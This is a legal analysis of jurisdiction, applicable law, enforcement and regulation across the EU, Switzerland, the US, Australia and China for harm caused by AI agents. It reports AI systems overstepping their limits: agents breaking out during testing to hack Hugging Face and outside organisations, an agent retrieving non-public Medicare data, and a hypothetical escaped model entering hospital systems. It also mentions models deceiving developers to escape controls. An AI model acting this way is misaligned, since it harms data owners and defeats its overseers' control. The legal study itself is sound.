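In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), an American publisher had put an article about a businessman from Victoria, Australia, on servers in New Jersey, and argued that the law of the servers' location should apply. Australia's High Court held that the harm occurred where readers downloaded the article, so Victorian law applied. The court gave little weight to the concern that publishers would face every country's law, because a publisher knows whom it is writing about and can find out where that person lives. The same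 reasoning works for an AI agent that writes about a named person, but not for one that deletes a stranger's files, since the agent may not know who the owner is or where they live.

*Wunner* is closer to a consumer's dealings with an AI service. A man in Austria lost almost €20,000 at an online casino run by a Maltese company that had no Austrian licence. The company went into liquidation, so he sued two of its directors in Austria. They argued that the damage had occurred in Malta and that Maltese law should apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Online games of chance* (2026) explains that the judges located the damage where the player habitually resides. Austria's ban on unlicensed online gambling protected him there, he had played from there, and online games are hard to place anywhere else.

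An assistant that gives unlicensed investment advice would raise much the same issue. The judgment also matters when the company that deployed an agent has no money left. According to *CJEU* (2026), a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), company law gives directors no more protection than the tort law of the country where the damage occurs.

The same commentary points out that the judgment, read literally, has an odd result. An Austrian visiting Malta would be subject to Austrian law when gambling online, but not when gambling in a local casino. Van Calster, in reply, complains that the outcome now depends too much on how the claimant words the claim, and that the Court has in effect given up on locating internet torts.

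If the Swiss owner had kept the files with a cloud service whose data centre was in Finland, it would be sensible to follow *Wunner* and treat the damage as occurring where the owner lives. The owner's residence is easier to establish than the server's location and has more to do with the loss. A court might hesitate, because the reasoning in *Wunner* depended partly on a national ban designed to protect players, and no similar ban protects private files in the cloud.

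The law on where purely financial loss occurs remains unsettled. If a trading agent's false statements lead investors in several countries to lose money, the damage could be located where they live, where their banks are or where the shares trade. The European Commission found no clear rule in the Court's decisions and listed the question for further study.

In *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, Pathak imagines an AI system trained in the United States, used by someone in India and hosted on a Chinese platform. The system produces a deepfake that defames a French citizen, and Pathak says that no country's law currently governs the liability. That seems to misdescribe what courts do, because a French judge with jurisdiction would apply French conflict-of-laws rules and arrive at some country's law. The difficulty is that a judge in another country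 might arrive at a different one.

### Suing in the United States

The Swiss owner could avoid the doubts about jurisdiction over the developer by suing it in California, where it is at home. The developer might then ask the court to send the case to a more convenient country, and American judges give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to a local claimant's.

Many American states choose the law for torts by the "most significant relationship" test in the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws. Section 145 lists the place of injury, the place of the conduct, the homes of the parties and the place where any relationship between them is centred. Judges weigh these connections by their importance to each issue, so different laws can govern different parts of a case. California instead compares the interests of the places involved and applies the law of the place whose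 interests would suffer more if its law were not applied.

California has an interest in regulating how the developer designed and tested its model there, while Switzerland has an interest in compensating its resident. If California law applied, the developer could not defend itself by blaming the technology, but it could still argue that its own conduct did not cause the harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* describes the new state law that sets these limits, Assembly Bill 316.

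Suing the German deployer in America is harder. The US Constitution requires a defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the state where the court sits. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a California actress to sue in her home state over a magazine article prepared in Florida, because its writer and editor had expressly aimed their conduct at California. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court added that the claimant cannot be the only link between the defendant and the state. It did not decide how to treat online contacts, and lower courts disagree, as Freshfields' *If You’re Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026) explains.

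In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian alleged that the payment company Shopify had installed tracking software on his phone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can aim at California even if it treats every other state the same way, as long as its contacts with California are its own choice rather than "random, isolated, or fortuitous". The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, had set a stricter test in *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), requiring that a company at least know a user is in the state before sending code to their browser.

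In *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied *Briskin* to an Estonian company that sells cryptocurrency trading software. The majority pointed to the company's Californian customers, the section on California privacy rights in its privacy policy, and its practice of working out customers' tax from their location. The dissenting judge replied that the claimants had not alleged that the company knew they were in California, and that most online businesses have similar privacy policies. The decision is not binding precedent, and the claim was about a data breach rather than anything the software had done by itself.

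The German deployer would therefore have difficulty avoiding a suit by Californian subscribers in their own state. A bystander in California has a much weaker case, because an unplanned deletion of a stranger's files looks like the kind of fortuitous contact that *Briskin* excludes. The bystander could try to show that the assistant's logs recorded the computer's location and that the deployer let the assistant continue. Goldman writes in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* that he could not explain to his students how Shopify "knew" where the browsers were, or how it could have avoided being sued in California. Both questions are harder to answer when an agent chooses for itself which sites and computers to access.

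No court appears to have applied these tests for jurisdiction or applicable law to harm that an AI agent caused on its own initiative. In August 2026 an American appeals court considered Amazon's claim that Perplexity's agents had covertly accessed customer accounts. The Independent Tribune notes, however, that those agents were acting for human users. The dispute was about a US computer-misuse statute and did not require a choice between countries' laws.

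### Whether the judgment can travel

A Swiss judgment against the German deployer would be fairly easy to enforce in Germany. The Lugano Convention, which links Switzerland with the EU, allows victims to sue where the harm occurred and generally obliges the other countries to recognise the judgment. Switzerland has no similar treaty with the United States.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to make civil judgments enforceable across a wider group of countries. The EU has joined. The United States signed in 2022, but signing alone does not bind American courts. Even between member countries, the convention would do little for the owner of the files. Its main ground for tort judgments, Article 5(1)(j), covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and deleted files are not tangible. It also requires that the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the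 country whose court gave the judgment, regardless of where the harm occurred.

An agent that controls a machine could cause physical damage, which would meet the first condition. But if it ran on servers in Ireland, followed an instruction from Spain and wrecked a car in Switzerland, a Swiss judgment would probably fail the second. The convention has other grounds for recognising a judgment, for example where the defendant resides in the country that gave it, has a branch there that gave rise to the claim, or defends the case without contesting jurisdiction. A well-advised foreign developer would avoid the last of these by contesting jurisdiction. The convention does not cover defamation or privacy.

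Countries may recognise more judgments under their own law than the convention requires. California often enforces foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction over the defendant. The developer could argue that it never aimed anything at Switzerland, which would raise the disagreement between *Briskin* and *Hasson* again at the enforcement stage. Unless the developer has assets in Switzerland, the owner may do better to sue in California from the start, even with American legal costs and possibly under California law.

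## Regulation and criminal law that reach foreign AI agents

The Swiss owner of the deleted files could also complain to regulators or prosecutors. They enforce only their own country's statutes, but several countries' statutes can cover the same act.

| Statute | Whom it could cover in the worked case | Link to the country |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Californian developer and the German company | Both supply the EU market |
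| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The German company, if the files held personal data | The company is established in the EU |
| Swiss Data Protection Act | The German company, on the same condition | The effects occurred in Switzerland |
| Swiss Criminal Code | Anyone who deleted the data intentionally | The data were in Switzerland |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if its model is large enough | The developer is in California |

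The German company might have to answer to data protection authorities in two countries over the same files.

### Three agents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies in three main cases. It covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It covers deployers in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union".

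The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, so the German company is a provider. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Spanish user with a lathe at home therefore has no duties under the Act.

The rules are easiest to apply to an agent sold in Europe. The German company is covered because it sells the assistant there. The Californian developer is normally covered too, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as placed on the EU market once its developer supplies it to a company that builds it into a product for that market. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its terms, in which case a company that ignores the exclusion takes on the duties for the model.

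Those duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Fewer duties currently apply to the assistant itself. The Act has banned certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

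The second agent runs only in the United States. An American recruitment firm uses it to rank job applicants and sends the shortlist to a factory in Poland. The firm falls under the Act because its client uses the output in the EU. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so most of the firm's duties have not yet taken effect. But if the agent inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion inference in the workplace, which is already in force, would probably apply.

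The law is less clear if an American client forwards the shortlist to Poland without telling the firm. Article 2 does not mention intention, but the preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". The preamble's version is fairer, because otherwise a customer could bring a supplier under EU law without the supplier's knowledge.

The third agent is an unreleased model that the Californian developer is testing in its laboratory. Suppose it gets onto the internet and enters a French hospital's computers. Nobody has placed the model on the EU market, and nobody in France is using its output in any ordinary sense.

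Two exclusions may also apply. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to cover a model that a company is developing as a product. Article 2(8) is more useful to the developer because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape.

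### The Commission's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission now has to decide how far these exclusions go. In the break-outs of summer 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

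Lawyers doubted that the Act applied, because both incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

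The Commission's best argument rests on the models that both companies already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires their developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. If the escaped agent came from the same run as a model on sale, the developer was arguably testing a product already on the market, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) would not apply. The companies have the better argument if the model is entirely new, at least until they release it. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which could read the exclusion more broadly.

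By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even if Article 2(8) protects the developer, other EU law applies to its research. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems on their territory, including access by people abroad. French prosecutors could therefore investigate the break-in at the hospital, but they would have to show that somebody intended it.

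### The Medicare portal

Australia faced this problem in 2026. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

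OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. Albanese called the privacy effects minor.

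Several experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). On 10 November, however, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties.

The geographical reach of Australian law does not explain that outcome. Section 476.3 of the federal Criminal Code applies the extended jurisdiction in section 15.1 to computer offences. Under section 15.1, a foreign company can commit such an offence entirely from abroad if a result of its conduct, such as access to data on an Australian government server, occurs in Australia. A foreign defendant has a defence if its conduct took place wholly in a country with no corresponding offence, but the United States has one in its Computer Fraud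 and Abuse Act. The Attorney-General would have to consent to a prosecution for conduct wholly abroad, which is a political decision.

Proving fault is much harder. Under section 478.1, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough for either. Because an AI agent has no legal personality, a prosecutor must prove intention and knowledge on the part of the person or company behind it. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted by Information Age, called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Causation might be easy to prove, though, because a person's conduct need only have contributed substantially to the access.

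Section 12.3 of the Code allows a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company even without a guilty employee, if the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence or if it failed to maintain a culture of compliance. A prosecutor could point to the missing safeguards and the agent's access to the internet. But the company must have authorised or permitted the offence, at least implicitly, and a poorly supervised experiment is weak evidence of that. OpenAI also cannot be treated as having known in June what it learned in August.

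The same problem would arise in most of the countries in the worked case. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which Australia, the United States, Germany, Spain and Switzerland have all joined, defines illegal access as an intentional act. The Swiss offence of damaging data also requires intention, so a prosecutor there would probably face the same problem with the deleted files. If several countries claim jurisdiction over an offence, the convention requires them to consult where appropriate but does not rank their claims.

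### Australia's proposed response

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* covered whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were sufficient. The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but it withheld the findings, so its legal analysis of the incident is not public.

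Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of the recommendations. The third is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The fourth is for legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. The eighth is for officials to explore criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a standalone "failure to prevent" offence, or both. If a model engages in harmful conduct, the offence would apply to the company that developed it if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

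Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024 a company has been liable if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version would not require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Parliament would still have to define harmful conduct, since a model cannot commit a crime as an associate can. It would also need to specify the offence's geographical reach, because a Californian developer's failure to take precautions happens in California. The place of the failure would matter less if harm in Australia were an element of the offence.

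The recommendation targets developers. In the worked case, a similar Swiss offence would cover the Californian company but might not cover the German company, which could have prevented the assistant from deleting files.

A reporting deadline would be easier to enforce than the new offence, because the company already knows what happened by the time it has to report, and the authorities need only compare dates. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia after documenting the incident. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny notes that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

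### China and the United States

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. They do not apply to companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. If a foreign service offered in China breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other bodies block it by technical means, without relying on a foreign court.

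The Interim Measures would not apply if an agent under test in California entered a company's systems in Shanghai, because nobody offered that agent to the Chinese public. The Cybersecurity Law is more relevant. Its provision on foreign attackers used to cover attacks on critical infrastructure, but amendments in force since January 2026 extend it to foreign organisations and individuals whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity in any way. The authorities may freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. Neither set of rules was written specifically for agents, and whether the law covers an accidental intrusion would depend on how broadly officials interpret "activities".

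American courts start from the opposite assumption, the presumption against extraterritoriality. They read a federal statute as applying only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If Congress has not, the conduct the statute focuses on must have taken place in the country, as the Supreme Court held in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). Congress did extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which expressly protects computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. American prosecutors could therefore consider the Medicare incident too. OpenAI is within their reach, but they would have to prove intentional access.

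Two state laws concern developers more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its definition is not limited to companies based in the state. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, so SB 53 covers part of what the EU's research exclusion may leave out. But developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Medicare incident caused neither.

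SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. LawAI, a legal research institute, applied similar wording to an agent that attacked a real target during a hacking evaluation. It said the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because nobody had designed the evaluation to elicit deception. But it was unsure whether the attack involved deception or only the use of every available means to finish the task.

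New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers large models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A foreign developer with customers in New York could therefore have to report incidents to both New York and the EU's AI Office.

Federal law could displace both statutes, but that would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

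### When the company is out of reach

A regulator may have a valid claim over a foreign company and still be unable to make it comply. In *LICRA v Yahoo* (2000), two French anti-racism organisations sued over Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. A Paris court ordered Yahoo to make the items inaccessible from France, with a penalty of 100,000 francs per day of delay. Experts had told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors by their internet addresses. Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable and won on free speech grounds in 2001. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006, but no majority of its judges agreed on whether American courts could enforce the order. By then Yahoo had already banned most such items under its own policy.

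*Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned how far a regulator's order should reach when the company has a local business. France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 because it removed links about people only from its European sites. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires search engines to remove such links only across the EU, but they must also seriously discourage users there from finding the links elsewhere. The court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal in a suitable case, after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

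Both courts could separate internet users by where they were when they viewed a page. The same approach works for an assistant that gives illegal advice to users in France, because its provider can switch the feature off there. It does not protect the Swiss owner of the files, who never used the assistant. To prevent another deletion in Switzerland, the company would have to detect that a computer was in Switzerland before the assistant acted on it, or make the assistant more careful everywhere, in which case an order from one country's regulator could change the product for all its users.

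The Clearview litigation shows that a statute can apply to a foreign company with no local customers. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold facial recognition searches to police forces and other government bodies. The UK's data protection regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022. A lower tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's clients were foreign authorities. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision and sent the case back. It held that data protection law applied because Clearview's service involved monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. By the same reasoning, an agent in Texas that compiles profiles of people in Manchester for an American client could fall under UK law.

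Fines against foreign companies can be hard to collect. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview, for a total of roughly €100 million, but it has no office in the EU and has largely ignored the fines. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that harder, because they have many European customers and the Commission can restrict their models' access to the market. Svantesson's idea of market sovereignty describes this difference well. A small developer with no sales in Europe could ignore fines as Clearview has, even if its agent did more damage.

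### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

A treaty could reduce these conflicts, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has drafted one on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members, and it still had too few at the end of 2025.

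States that ratify the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies for violations. The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other means, so the convention creates no uniform set of duties for developers.

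The convention defines its research exemption more precisely than the AI Act does. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore probably cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory into a hospital's records. Amending Article 2(8) of the AI Act along similar lines would settle much of the dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic. The convention also requires states to cooperate and exchange information about AI's effects on rights, but it has no rule for choosing between their laws. If Germany and Switzerland both ratified it, each could still apply its own statutes to the deleted files.
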